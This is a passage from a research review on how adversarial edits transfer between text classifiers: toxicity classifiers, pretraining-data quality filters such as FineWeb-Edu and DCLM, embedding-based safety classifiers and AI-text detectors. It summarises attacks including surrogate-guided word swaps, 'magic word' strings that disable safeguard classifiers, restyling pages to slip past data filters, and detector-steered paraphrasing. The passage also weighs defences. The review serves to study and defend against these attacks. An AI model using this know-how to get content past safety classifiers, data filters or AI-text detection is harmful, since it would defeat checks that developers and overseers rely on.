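*On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2022) provides a better test of an independent target. The attacker can query one classifier, the surrogate, and replaces the words that contribute most to the surrogate's classification with similar words until the surrogate no longer labels the tweet offensive. Rusert et al. then ran the altered tweets through the other classifiers.

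Three of the classifiers, NULI, Vradivchev and MIDAS, were entries in a 2019 competition and were trained on the same collection of tweets, OLID. NULI and Vradivchev are based on BERT, and MIDAS combines the votes of three neural networks. Google built the fourth, Perspective, with its own data, definition and design. A fifth looked for words on a list of offensive terms. The table shows the share of 240 offensive test tweets that each classifier caught at first, and how many percentage points it then lost.

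| | NULI | Vradivchev | MIDAS | Perspective | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before the attack | 61% | 69% | 66% | 68% | 54% |
| Loss, surrogate NULI | – | 41 | 33 | 34 | 24 |
| Loss, surrogate Vradivchev | 28 | – | 33 | 28 | 22 |
| Loss, surrogate MIDAS | 17 | 35 | – | 26 | 19 |
| Loss, surrogate Perspective | 20 | 36 | 30 | – | 17 |

Perspective lost 29 points on average, compared with 22 for NULI, 32 for MIDAS and 37 for Vradivchev, so it had no clear advantage from not being trained on OLID. NULI and Vradivchev both use BERT and share their training data, yet the gap between them is larger than the gap between Perspective and either NULI or MIDAS. Rusert and colleagues attribute the difference between NULI and Vradivchev to preprocessing, since Vradivchev's system deletes very common words and so loses context.

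These results use replacement words from a public set of word vectors. The team also tried vectors tuned on 8.5 million deleted tweets, but they had first removed every tweet that any of the tested classifiers other than Perspective flagged as offensive. An outside attacker would not have those classifiers' labels to filter the tweets, so the results with the public vectors are the fairer comparison.

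Perspective originally caught 68% of the tweets and lost 29 points after the attack, so the edits fooled it on at least 43% of the tweets it had caught. The evidence is clearer on a second, larger collection. Perspective caught 97% of the 3,002 offensive tweets there before the attack, so its own errors can explain almost none of the 39 to 50 points it lost. NULI and MIDAS lost about as much.

The rates for all the targets are probably too high as measures of evasion, because some replacements may have made a tweet milder, and a classifier was then right to let it pass. Crowd workers judged 50 altered tweets from the second collection and found that 31 kept their full meaning, 17 kept part of it and 2 lost it. The loss of meaning should affect all the targets about equally, so it does not undermine the finding that Perspective did no better than classifiers trained on the same data as the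 surrogate.

However, toxicity is a more favourable case for transfer than quality, which has no common vocabulary. People largely agree on which words are offensive, so companies that collect data separately still end up with many of the same cues.

### How the choice of good examples biases a quality filter

The labels of the DCLM classifier do not come from anyone's judgement of individual web pages. *DataComp-LM* used synthetic instructions and Reddit answers as good examples and random web pages as bad ones. Many of the random pages are perfectly good. With equal numbers of each, the best score that a classifier can learn for a page x is:

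score(x) = p(x) / ( p(x) + w(x) )

Here p(x) is how common pages like x are among the good examples, and w(x) is how common they are among the random web pages. The formula doesn't measure quality. Suppose that news articles make up 0.1% of the good examples and 20% of the random pages, while question-and-answer pages make up 50% of the good examples and 2% of the random pages. A classifier that recognized only the type of page would give every news article 0.005 and every question-and-answer page 0.96, regardless of how well it was written.

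Seo and colleagues found a bias of this kind when they trained a fastText classifier with the same sources of good and bad examples. Many of the texts that it gave a 0% chance of being high quality were well-formed and often resembled news articles, while many that it gave 100% were noise. The team suggests that news scored low because it is common on the web but nearly absent from the good examples, which are mostly questions and answers. They suggest that noise scored high because the instruction data contains a lot of code and mathematics, and a small model can learn to favour the symbols without being able to tell whether they make sense. Both explanations concern selected extreme cases, and the team did not test them by changing the examples.

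*DataComp-LM* deleted the headings "See Also" and "References" from Wikipedia articles before trying the articles as good examples for a classifier. At least one of these headings appears in 90% of articles, so the classifier could have learned to look for them and ignore the rest of the page.

The formula also gives a rough prediction about transfer between filters with different good examples. Taking the logarithm of the odds, it becomes:

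log( score / (1 − score) ) = log p(x) − log w(x)

If two filters use similar random web pages as bad examples, they share the second term. An edit that makes a page ten times less typical of the web, for instance by removing menus and sales phrases, adds about 2.3 to the log-odds of both filters. An edit that makes a page ten times more typical of questions and answers adds about 2.3 to the log-odds of a DCLM-style filter, but may add nothing for a filter whose good examples are textbooks. Small models only approximate this formula, so the size of the effect on real filters could be quite different.

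IBM uses two filters with the same fastText design, the DCLM classifier and its own. Emami Gohari and colleagues trained IBM's own classifier on synthetic text and on pages that a language model had rated as highly educational. Rewriting a page as questions and answers should therefore help less against that classifier than against the DCLM one. It should help more against the Olmo 3 filter, whose positive examples include both of DCLM's sources.

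## Classifiers that share an encoder, a labelling model or a public dataset

A developer who trains a filter in private usually combines a downloaded encoder, scores from a downloadable language model and pages from a public web collection. The only secret parts may be a small layer of weights and a threshold.

Other classifiers share parts of the FineWeb-Edu filter's recipe. NVIDIA built its *NemoCurator FineWeb Mixtral Edu Classifier* by having a different language model score the pages that the FineWeb team had labelled, then fine-tuning the same encoder (that is, continuing to train it on the new task). The German filter in *Repetition over Diversity* uses a newer version of that encoder. *Finance Document Classifier* uses the original version to pick out documents about finance.

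| Filter | Encoder | Labelling model | Pages labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Snowflake-Arctic-Embed-M, frozen | Llama-3-70B | 460,000 from FineWeb |
| NVIDIA's version | The same, fine-tuned | Mixtral 8x22B | The same collection of pages |
| German education filter | Version 2.0, fine-tuned | Llama-3.3-70B | 500,000 from the German part of FineWeb2 |
| Finance filter | Snowflake-Arctic-Embed-M | Qwen2.5-72B | 110,000 from CulturaX |

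These filters are all downloadable, but a company that followed the same recipe and published nothing would have the same ancestors.

### What a public encoder gives away

An outsider who guesses which encoder a filter uses can download it and learn how the filter splits text, how much of a page it can process at once and which texts it treats as similar. Knowing the tokenization alone can be enough for some attacks, such as the character edits that worked on all five versions of Laya.

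The vectors matter most when the developer freezes the encoder. The filter's score for a text x is then w · f(x) + b, where f(x) is the encoder's vector and only w and b are private. The outsider can't see w, but can look for an edited page x′ whose vector is close to that of a page y that any sensible filter would accept. The two scores can then differ only by a limited amount:

difference in score ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖f(x′) − f(y)‖

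If w has length 4, the two vectors are 0.1 apart, and y scores 4.0, then the edited page scores at least 3.6, whatever labels the developer used to fit w. That is above the usual threshold of 3. Getting the vectors that close is hard for the attacker, because developers train encoders of this type to place texts with similar meanings together, so an edit that keeps the page's meaning may not move its vector far.

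Researchers first showed the problem on image classifiers. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* found that knowing the public pretrained model is enough to attack a classifier made by retraining only that model's last layers. *Headless Horseman* (2020) describes a similar attack that did not need the final layer or the list of categories, and it lowered one image classifier's accuracy by more than 40%.

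Lowering a classifier's accuracy is easier than getting a page accepted by a filter. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) points out that earlier attacks through a shared encoder only tried to make the classifier wrong, without controlling which wrong answer it gave. A filter like FineWeb-Edu, which keeps less than a tenth of the text it scores, would probably reject a page whose vector had been moved in an arbitrary direction, so an attacker needs to move the vector towards those of accepted pages.

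*Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of classifier for harmful text, all trained on the output of one public embedding model. Adding the same short strings to the text brought all three close to random guessing, and correcting a bias in the model's vectors restored much of their performance. The type of classifier made little difference, as we would expect from the formula when the encoder stays frozen.

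### Pal and Tople's attacks through GloVe and BERT

In *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, Pal and Tople (2020) attacked text classifiers built from a public "teacher" model. The attacker could inspect the teacher freely, but could only send the private "student" classifier a limited number of texts and read the probabilities it returned. Because the attack used these queries, its success rates don't measure transfer alone. Someone who writes web pages usually can't query a developer's filter.

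In one experiment by Pal and Tople, the teacher was BERT and the student sorted news articles into real and fake with 92.1% accuracy. They chose a real article that the student had classified with high confidence, then added its sentences one at a time to 100 short fake articles. As they added sentences, the fake articles' vectors in the public BERT model moved towards the real article's, and the share that the student still classified as fake fell from 100% to 61%.

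The student differed little from its teacher. Pal and Tople set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, a thousand times lower for BERT than for the new layer on top. They expected the student's vectors to stay very similar to the public ones, almost as if BERT had been frozen.

Article length may account for some of the 39% success rate. In the training data, 72% of the real articles reached BERT's limit of 512 tokens, compared with 45% of the fake ones, and the student had learned to treat short articles as fake. When Pal and Tople shortened articles, accuracy on the real ones fell from about 90% to 12%, while accuracy on the fake ones rose to 100%. Adding almost any sentences to a short fake article might therefore have made it look more real. Adding sentences from another fake article would have separated the effect of length from the effect of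 real news content. The labels are also in some doubt, because a fake story with several sentences of real news pasted in is no longer entirely fake.

The other experiments used GloVe, a public set of word vectors, as the teacher. Pal and Tople sent the student single words, recorded the class it gave each one, and trained a stand-in on these answers, starting from the public vectors. The stand-in then had to predict the class for the rest of the student's 43,348 words. Here is its accuracy on the fake-news task, where guessing would give about 50%.

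| Student's word vectors | 10 words queried | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random at the start | 51.9% | 52.2% | 52.5% | 56.6% |
| GloVe, fine-tuned | 59.9% | 61.5% | 62.4% | 73.2% |
| GloVe, frozen | 67.1% | 78.2% | 89.3% | 95.5% |

With frozen public vectors, 1,000 queries revealed most of what the student had learned about individual words. Fine-tuning the vectors cut the stand-in's accuracy from 89.3% to 62.4%. When the student used no public vectors, the queries revealed almost nothing beyond the words they contained. These results are the study's clearest evidence that a public component helps an outsider.

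The attack's success rates followed a different order. With up to a fifth of the words replaced, the fine-tuned student labelled real articles as fake 89.3% of the time, and the frozen one did so 75.3% of the time. Getting fake articles labelled as real matters more to someone trying to evade a filter, and this worked 70.5% of the time against the fine-tuned student and 54.1% against the frozen one.

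The likely reason is that the fine-tuned student behaved more like a classifier that adds up a score for each word. Such sums gave the correct class 97.4% of the time for that student, compared with 85.8% for the frozen one. The attack relied on these sums, and its queries had covered the most common words, so it had exact scores for most of each article and a poorer stand-in weakened it only slightly.

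Pal and Tople conclude that building on a public model makes a classifier easier to fool. They compared their success rate on film reviews, 96.7%, with published rates for attacks on classifiers trained from scratch. The highest of those was 97%, for an attack allowed unlimited queries. They did not test the same attack on a student that started from random vectors, which is the comparison their conclusion needs. Their rates are probably also too high, because the replacement words could change the meaning, as when a film's "plot" became its "assassination" in one of their examples.

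### How much fine-tuning removes

When a developer fine-tunes the encoder, the public copy becomes a less exact guide to the private one. If training moves the vector of any text by at most ε, the distance between two texts can grow by up to 2ε, and the limit becomes:

difference in score ≤ ‖w‖ · ( ‖f(x′) − f(y)‖ + 2ε )

In the earlier example, an ε of 0.05 lowers the guaranteed score from 3.6 to 3.2, so the page still passes. With an ε of 0.5, the formula no longer guarantees that it passes. It might pass anyway, because fine-tuning may move similar texts in the same direction, but the outsider can no longer tell from the public encoder whether it will.

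Pal and Tople tried stronger fine-tuning by raising BERT's learning rate to that of the new layer. They expected this to make the sentence attack harder, but the student's accuracy fell from 92% to 70%, which they take as a sign that fine-tuning is a poor defence. However, they tested only two extreme rates, and developers use rates in between. The German filter's encoder was fine-tuned at rates up to 0.0001, a hundred times Pal and Tople's lower rate and a tenth of their higher one. In early tests for *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), a filter that judges web pages line by line, fine-tuning the whole encoder gave better results than training only a new layer on a frozen one, so using fine-tuning as a defence need not reduce accuracy.

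One experiment suggests that the way a classifier gives its answer also matters. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways to turn RoBERTa into a classifier. In the conventional method, the developer adds a new output layer that reads a summary vector of the text. In the prompt-based method, the developer places the text in a template with a blank, and the word the model chooses for the blank is the verdict. A hate-speech classifier, for example, might fill the blank with "hate" or "harmless". RoBERTa learned to fill in hidden words during pretraining, so the prompt-based classifier keeps the model's original prediction format. Both methods update the whole network.

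The team searched for short phrases that made the pretrained model fill in blanks in Wikipedia text incorrectly. This search used no classifier or labelled data. They inserted the phrases into texts for six tasks, including the detection of fake reviews, fake news and hate speech. For the conventional classifiers, they searched for a separate set of phrases that shifted the pretrained model's summary vector as far as possible. An attack succeeded if any of the phrases tried (three from the first search) changed a correct answer. The results are averages over the six tasks for phrases of five words.

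| Classifier | Random phrases | Phrases found on the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | 17.7% | 49.9% |
| Conventional | 7.0% | 9.3% |

On the conventional classifiers, three-word phrases had a success rate of 4.0%, slightly below the 4.8% for random ones. The team's plots of the summary vectors showed a large shift from fine-tuning and little movement from the phrases.

In the prompt-based experiment, the developers had only 16 training examples per class, or 64 for fake reviews and fake news. The phrases worked less well as that number rose, and results varied widely between templates and tasks. A commercial filter trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples would be a harder target.

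Keeping the choice of pretrained model secret did little to help. Phrases found on RoBERTa fooled prompt-based classifiers built on BERT 41.3% of the time. The team did not test random phrases on BERT, so part of that figure may be errors that random phrases would also cause. The phrases were mostly leftover text from web pages, such as buttons and menus, and the team attributes their effect to misleading associations that the pretrained models learned from badly cleaned web data.

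The conventional result is reassuring only if the attacker uses just the raw encoder. An attacker who also has suitable labels can fine-tune a copy of the encoder and optimize texts against that copy. This is an ordinary transfer attack between two similar classifiers, like those Yuan and colleagues ran within the BERT family. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, also assumes that attacks through a public encoder can survive fine-tuning, and aims to prevent this.

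### The labelling model and its prompt

Filters with different encoders can also share a labelling model. The FineWeb team published its labelling prompt, and the model it used, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, is downloadable. An outsider can therefore use the model to rate a draft page by the same rules that produced the filter's training labels. With enough computing power, the outsider could also label new pages and train a surrogate on them.

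Other developers often pick the same labelling models because those models do best in their tests. The German team chose Llama-3.3-70B over Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B after it averaged 71 on a set of mostly German tests and the other two each averaged 58. The team used the FineWeb-Edu prompt, and also used its own prompt for two other filters, for coherence and information value. Godey and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B with their own criteria for their French and English filter.

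*Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) used FineWeb-Edu's grading scale and chose its labelling model by testing candidates on 100 texts. People had scored 50 of them, and the other 50 were translated FineWeb-Edu pages that kept their scores from FineWeb-Edu's public classifier. Candidates that agreed with the public classifier therefore had an advantage, so some of its preferences may have passed into the Romanian filter without any shared weights.

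A filter inherits only some of its labelling model's errors. If the model consistently overrates a common type of page, such as anything set out as a lesson, the mistake appears in thousands of labels and the filter will learn it. A rare mistake leaves no clear pattern to learn. Errors pass only from the labelling model to the filter, so there is no reason to expect a page that exploits a quirk of the filter to fool the labelling model. A page that the labelling model overrates is therefore more likely to fool several filters trained on its labels than a page optimized against just one of them.

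The Turkish filter reproduces its labelling model only approximately. The encoder in *MoganBert-TR* matched the labelling model's exact score on 70.7% of test documents and came within one point on 93.9%. The final fastText filter was in turn an imperfect copy of the encoder. The percentages are for ordinary documents, so they don't measure how the filters respond to edited ones.

None of these projects measured transfer between filters that share a labelling model. NVIDIA's filter would make a good test because it shares its encoder and training pages with FineWeb-Edu's filter but uses labels from a different model. As with human annotators, random disagreements between the two labelling models should matter little. Only consistent differences, such as one model always rating computer code higher, should make the filters score documents differently. Fine-tuning would also add some differences.

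### Public training data

A public training set can reveal which cues a filter relies on before anyone runs a classifier, as when Yuan and colleagues attacked their models with word counts alone. Anyone with the article collection could also have found the length cue in Pal and Tople's student model by comparing the lengths of real and fake articles, without using BERT or querying the student.

Toxicity classifiers are especially exposed to this because many use the Jigsaw comments. Among quality filters, the DCLM and Olmo 3 classifiers share two public sources of good examples, so an outsider could train a fastText model on those and random web pages without downloading either filter. IBM's own classifier would be harder to copy this way, because an outsider would have to know which 400,000 documents Emami Gohari and colleagues chose.

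A classifier can be copied most closely when all its parts are public. FineWeb-Edu's encoder, labels and labelled pages are all downloadable, so a developer who privately refitted its regression to get its own filter would change little more than the random seed. Adding private pages to the public ones would help to the extent that the filter learned different associations from them.

### One general model with a new question

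Instead of training a classifier, some developers ask a general language model a question about each document, as *DataComp-LM* did in one of the filters it tested. The question may be private, but every customer uses the same tokenizer and weights. In the *FlipJev* tests, a phrase optimized for one question often changed the answers to others, so an outsider may be able to prepare an adversarial document without knowing the developer's question.

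Fine-tuning the general model for the task may not remove the problem. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that language models fine-tuned from a public model inherit weaknesses from it. This seems to differ from the 2022 result for conventional classifiers, perhaps because a fine-tuned language model still works by predicting words, as the prompt-based classifiers did. Safety classifiers such as Llama Guard are fine-tuned language models that write out their verdicts, so they are closer to this case than to an encoder with a new output layer.

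## Rewriting a whole document instead of changing words

Most of the attacks described so far change a few words or characters or add a phrase, and they transfer best between classifiers that share a vocabulary, an encoder or training data. An author can instead rewrite the whole page to resemble text that filters usually accept. If good classifiers largely agree on what acceptable text looks like, such a page should also get past filters that share none of these with the surrogate, and the author may not need a surrogate at all.

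### Web pages restyled like Wikipedia

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz ran the most direct test of this idea on quality filters. They drew 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct restyle each one as a Wikipedia article. The model had to keep all the facts, add none and leave the length about the same. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu and the two NVIDIA filters, which learned from the scores of three different labelling models. The last column of the table gives the pages that scored below the usual threshold of 3 before the restyling and reached it afterwards.

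| Filter | Labelling model | Mean score, original | Mean score, restyled | Newly admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama-3-70B | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NVIDIA, first version | Mixtral 8x22B | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NVIDIA, second version | Nemotron-4 | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz report in their abstract that restyling got about 7% of pages past the FineWeb-Edu filter, but their results section gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu and "over 7%" for the Mixtral-based filter. The 7% and 6% for FineWeb-Edu may have different denominators. FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of the text it scores, so 6% of all pages would be about 6.6% of the rejected ones. On either figure, restyling alone got about one rejected page in 15 accepted. That is a small chance for an author with a single page, but if every site restyled its pages, the accepted set could grow by more than half.

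The mean rise in score is a poor guide to the number of pages that get through. The Nemotron-based filter's mean rose by 0.41 and FineWeb-Edu's by 0.30, yet FineWeb-Edu admitted more new pages. The number admitted depends on how many pages near the threshold move above it, and a large rise for pages that started near zero changes no decisions. At a stricter threshold of 4, FineWeb-Edu still admitted about 1% of the restyled pages, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz consider it the weakest of the three filters at that end of the scale.

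In one of their examples, a chatty note about a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it scored 0.52. The restyled version, which added a heading and called the writer "a user", scored 2.76, which would pass when rounded to 3. A post inviting readers to answer a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, which still fails, and an advertisement for a classroom exercise on binary code barely moved, from 4.17 to 4.15. Three examples prove little, but it makes sense that informal pages with plain facts in them would gain the most from a formal style.

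In a second test, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted FineWeb pages into 26 domains with an NVIDIA classifier, took 20,000 pages from each and scored the original and restyled versions with FineWeb-Edu. The restyled pages scored higher on average in every domain. In "Books and Literature", the 25th percentile of the restyled pages was just below the median of the originals. Scores also varied widely between domains, with science near the top, so a page's subject can still matter more than its style.

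### What the rise in scores measures

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz applied the same fixed change to every page rather than optimizing pages against a filter, so the percentages in the table are not transfer rates. Calculating a transfer rate would require knowing how many of the pages that restyling got past FineWeb-Edu also got past the Nemotron-based filter. If both filters had rejected the same originals, shares of 6% and 5% would be compatible with any transfer rate from zero to about 83%. The true rate is probably well above zero, since pages near one filter's threshold are likely to be near the other's, but only a page-by-page comparison can measure it.

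All three filters also use the same encoder, which could by itself make them respond alike to headings and formal sentences. They therefore differ mostly in their labels and in how far NVIDIA adjusted the encoder. Neither difference helped against restyling, and the Mixtral-based filter, whose encoder NVIDIA fine-tuned, had the largest rise. A similar test on a fastText filter such as DCLM's would show whether the effect also occurs in a filter with a different design.

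Some of the rise may be deserved. The FineWeb team's instructions to its labelling model reward good organization as well as educational content. A disorganized page can earn the second point, but a page should be coherent to earn the third. A useful but messy page that becomes clear may therefore deserve to move from 2 to 3, which takes it over the filter's usual threshold. However, the third point also requires content that is suitable for teaching and relevant to school subjects, and restyling the tea note did not add any.

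Human ratings of both versions would separate the two cases. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found a 0.77-point gap between Llama-3.1-70B and their raters, students in a language-processing course, but that gap bears on the separate question of whether the labelling model is too generous. Their choice of documents probably widened the gap, because they spread the 100 documents evenly over the labelling model's scores. Most web pages score about 1, so the sample contains far more high scores than the web does, and high scores are the most likely to be too high by chance.

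A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the model and the students both give ordinary pages an average of 1.2, and that the students' score rises by 0.7 for each extra point from the model. If the model's scores for a set of documents are spread evenly from 0 to 5, they average 2.5, while the students' scores average 1.2 + 0.7 × 1.3, or about 2.1. The students' average is 0.4 points lower although the model has no general bias. The labelling model may well be too generous, but 0.77 is probably an overestimate of how much, and it doesn't measure how much of the gain from restyling was unearned.

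### Rewriting and word changes compared

Researchers have tested rewriting much more thoroughly on AI-text detectors, classifiers that judge whether a language model wrote a text. Like someone writing a web page, someone trying to evade a detector may only be able to test the text on a different classifier from the one that will score it.

*MASH* (Gu, Li and Hu, 2026) compared a dozen attacks on machine-written texts from six domains. One of them, HMGC, changes individual words. Another, from *GradEscape* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2025), trains a small language model to rewrite the text while staying close to the original. Neither attack could use the target's internal workings, so Gu and colleagues built both using stand-in detectors trained on separate texts. The first target was another RoBERTa detector, trained for each domain, which classified over 98% of ordinary texts correctly. The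 second, Binoculars, needs no training and compares how well two language models predict the text. For each of these two attacks, the table shows the share of 100 machine-written texts per domain that each target classified as human-written after the attack.

| Domain | RoBERTa, word changes | RoBERTa, rewriting | Binoculars, word changes | Binoculars, rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 4% | 22% | 32% | 64% |
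| Reuters news | 1% | 2% | 41% | 62% |
| Short fiction | 15% | 0% | 31% | 37% |
| Humanities | 3% | 37% | 69% | 87% |
| Social science | 7% | 52% | 68% | 88% |
| Science and technology | 3% | 38% | 73% | 95% |

Rewriting did better than changing words in 11 of the 12 comparisons. On average it succeeded about 25% of the time against RoBERTa, compared with 6% for word changes, and 72% of the time against Binoculars, compared with 52%. This is reasonable evidence that rewriting transfers better, although the attacks differ in more than the size of the unit they change, and they altered the texts by different amounts. The two approaches can also overlap. Meng and colleagues found that their rewriting model changed only a few words in one set of news stories that were easy to disguise.

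Rewriting is much less dependable without a detector to guide it. In the same experiment, Gu and colleagues used DIPPER, a large paraphrasing model. Against RoBERTa, DIPPER succeeded on 51% to 57% of texts in the three academic domains, compared with 7% to 11% for TextFooler, the word-swapping attack. In the other three domains, DIPPER succeeded on at most 7% of texts and TextFooler on 29% to 59%. TextFooler had the advantage of querying the target thousands of times for each text, so this comparison doesn't measure transfer. But it suggests that paraphrasing a text doesn't automatically make a classifier more likely to accept it.

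Gu and colleagues offer an explanation for why small edits are weak. They measured how much each word or word piece contributed to a detector's classification. In some texts, a few pieces had most of the influence, and a local edit could reverse the classification. In others, the influence was spread over the whole text, and most edits changed pieces that had little effect. A fastText filter that averages over a long web page resembles the second case.

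Replacing individual characters can also work against many detectors. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) included an attack that swaps letters for look-alikes from other alphabets without consulting any detector. It cut the average detection rate of four detectors from 45.0% to 3.4%, compared with 28.4% for a plain paraphrase. A developer can undo this attack by converting the look-alikes back to ordinary characters before scoring, but there is no comparable cleaning step for a change of style.

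### Rewriting steered by one detector

Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, had a language model reword machine-written texts, using one detector's score to guide its choice of words. They tested the reworded texts on eight detectors. For the six that don't rely on watermarks, they used 2,000 machine-written and 2,000 human texts of 100 to 500 tokens. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, then counted how many machine-written texts it still caught. In the table, the guiding detector was RoBERTa-Large, which OpenAI trained to recognize GPT-2's output.

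| Detector | Unaltered | Plain paraphrase | Steered by RoBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large (the guide) | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 18.2% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% |
| GLTR | 17.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| KGW watermark | 100.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Unigram watermark | 99.9% | 60.9% | 29.4% |

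Averaged over the eight detectors, steered rewriting cut detection by 87.88% of its original level, and plain paraphrasing cut it by 30.27%. The steered average includes the guide detector, which the attack was bound to fool, and two watermark detectors, which look for a statistical pattern that the generating model planted in its word choices. Any thorough rewording damages such a pattern, so the results on these two are weak evidence about whether classifiers share preferences. Without these three detectors, the average cut is still about 89%.

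A more serious qualification is that most of the detectors were weak. At this strict threshold, five of the six that don't use watermarks caught only 12% to 32% of the unaltered texts. RADAR's 64% cut, for example, was a fall from 12.4% to 4.4%, which matters little to someone whose text would probably have passed anyway. MAGE is more informative because it caught 76.8% of the unaltered texts. At least 81% of those escaped after the steered rewriting, even though MAGE wasn't used to steer it. MAGE's detection rate fell to 4.5% when MAGE itself was the guide, and to between 14.2% and 29.1% with the other three guides that Cheng and colleagues tried, so a different guide still achieved most of the reduction.

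The result for RADAR also depends on the measure. RADAR had a 0.767 chance of scoring a random machine-written text above a random human one before the attack, and a 0.768 chance after it. The steered texts had moved away from the extreme end of RADAR's scale, where the threshold lies, without scoring as more human overall. Plain paraphrasing had raised that chance to 0.881, perhaps because RADAR's developers trained it on paraphrased text, so the steering did offset the increase from paraphrasing.

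Cheng and colleagues argue that the attack transfers because every good detector has to learn roughly what human writing looks like to avoid misclassifying it. Text that moves closer to what one detector has learned therefore moves closer to what they have all learned. The gap between plain and steered rewriting fits this explanation, but the detectors could also be similar in other ways that would produce the same gap, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

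The steered texts remained readable. GPT-4o rated them 4.48 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.75 for plain paraphrases. A language model may miss shifts in meaning that a careful human reader would notice, but the difference is small, so the attack is unlikely to have succeeded only by spoiling the texts.

### Limits found in later tests

Ranganath and Ramesh trained a rewriting model against two detectors, RoBERTa-Large and Fast-DetectGPT, and kept Binoculars and MAGE out of the training. They tested it on 14,656 machine-written texts, again at a 1% false-alarm rate. They also tested AuthorMist, an earlier rewriting model trained against only one detector, and a simplified version of Cheng and colleagues' method, in which RoBERTa-Large chose the best of four finished paraphrases.

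| Detector | Unaltered | Plain paraphrase | Best of four | Trained on one detector | Trained on two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 20.3% | 11.1% | 5.8% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 38.8% | 14.8% | 9.2% | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | 36.7% | 15.8% | 5.1% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| MAGE | 84.3% | 72.0% | 66.6% | 65.1% | 8.9% |

MAGE still caught about two thirds or more of the texts under three of the attacks, and only the model trained on two detectors got most texts past it. MAGE's detection rate here was 66.6%, whereas Cheng and colleagues had reduced it to 14.2%, probably because choosing among four finished paraphrases steers the text much less than influencing every word.

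Some of MAGE's resistance may come from the choice of test texts. Both teams took them from the collection of human and machine-written texts that comes with MAGE and shares its name, so MAGE scored the kind of text it had learned from, while the other detectors scored unfamiliar text. When Meng and colleagues attacked detectors whose training data differed from the texts under attack, success rates usually went up, which they attributed to the detectors' poor performance on unfamiliar text. Those higher rates partly reflect more texts passing without any modification, so they should not count as better transfer.

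The model trained on two detectors succeeded, but its rewrites preserved the original meaning poorly. Ranganath and Ramesh used a separate language model to estimate whether the original and the rewrite each follow logically from the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, plain paraphrases scored 0.967, AuthorMist's rewrites 0.829 and the rewrites from the model trained on two detectors 0.316. An automatic judge rated that model's texts 2.64 out of 5 for similarity to the original, against 4.06 for plain paraphrases. The correct label for an AI-text detector stays the same even if the meaning changes, because a machine still wrote the text. But an author who wants a particular claim in a training corpus would gain nothing from a rewrite that changes the claim.

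Gu and colleagues found that attacks can transfer in only one direction. Their attack trains a rewriting model using the target's answers and then polishes the result. Texts built against either of two detectors trained on labelled examples also fooled Binoculars, but texts built against Binoculars did not fool the trained detectors. They attribute this to Binoculars' reliance on a simple statistic of how predictable a text is, which an attack can change without making the text read like human writing. Trained detectors respond to many more features, so an attack that satisfies them usually satisfies the statistic too. Yuan and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between BERT and simpler models. In both cases, attacks transferred better when they were built against the more demanding classifier.

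Gu and colleagues trained RoBERTa detectors on one domain and tested the same attack with texts from another. The attack worked well between most pairs of domains, but its success rate was close to zero for pairs that included Reuters news. News agencies write in a concise, neutral style, while the attack had learned a more varied one from essays and similar texts. The Reuters detector even classified most samples from two general collections as machine-written, so the attack did not work on Reuters until the team switched to a collection of news articles.

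This result is the strongest evidence against the agreement explanation in the detector studies. If all detectors had learned the same features of human writing, text in an essay style should have passed the Reuters detector. What a detector accepts as human depends on the human texts in its training data. Rewriting transfers when the texts the target accepts resemble those the surrogate accepts, and an author who guesses wrong about what the target accepts may do worse than with the original text.

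Results on commercial detectors again show why the unmodified pass rate is needed. Gu and colleagues got 59% of their altered Reuters texts past the service Scribbr, but in a separate check Scribbr had caught only 36% of unaltered machine-written Reuters texts, so about 64% were already passing. On essays, the attack clearly had an effect, raising the pass rate from about 46% to 95%.

### Defences tested on detectors

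Meng and colleagues tested a defence in which a language model paraphrases every text before the detector sees it, both in training and in use. This gives human and machine-written texts much the same style, so the detector has to rely on their content. Attack success fell below 20% on one collection of news stories and below 10% on three others, with one exception. On those three, the detector's accuracy on ordinary texts dropped by 1 to 5 points. On the news stories, it fell from 91.7% to 60.9%, and the share of human texts that the detector flagged rose from 14.8% to 64.3%. Evidently, the human and machine-written news stories had differed mostly in style.

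The equivalent for a quality filter would be to restyle every page before scoring it, which should cancel most of the advantage an author gets from restyling one page. This would take even more computation than having a large model read every page, because the model would also have to rewrite every page. The threshold would have to change too, since restyling raised the average scores from all three filters that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested.

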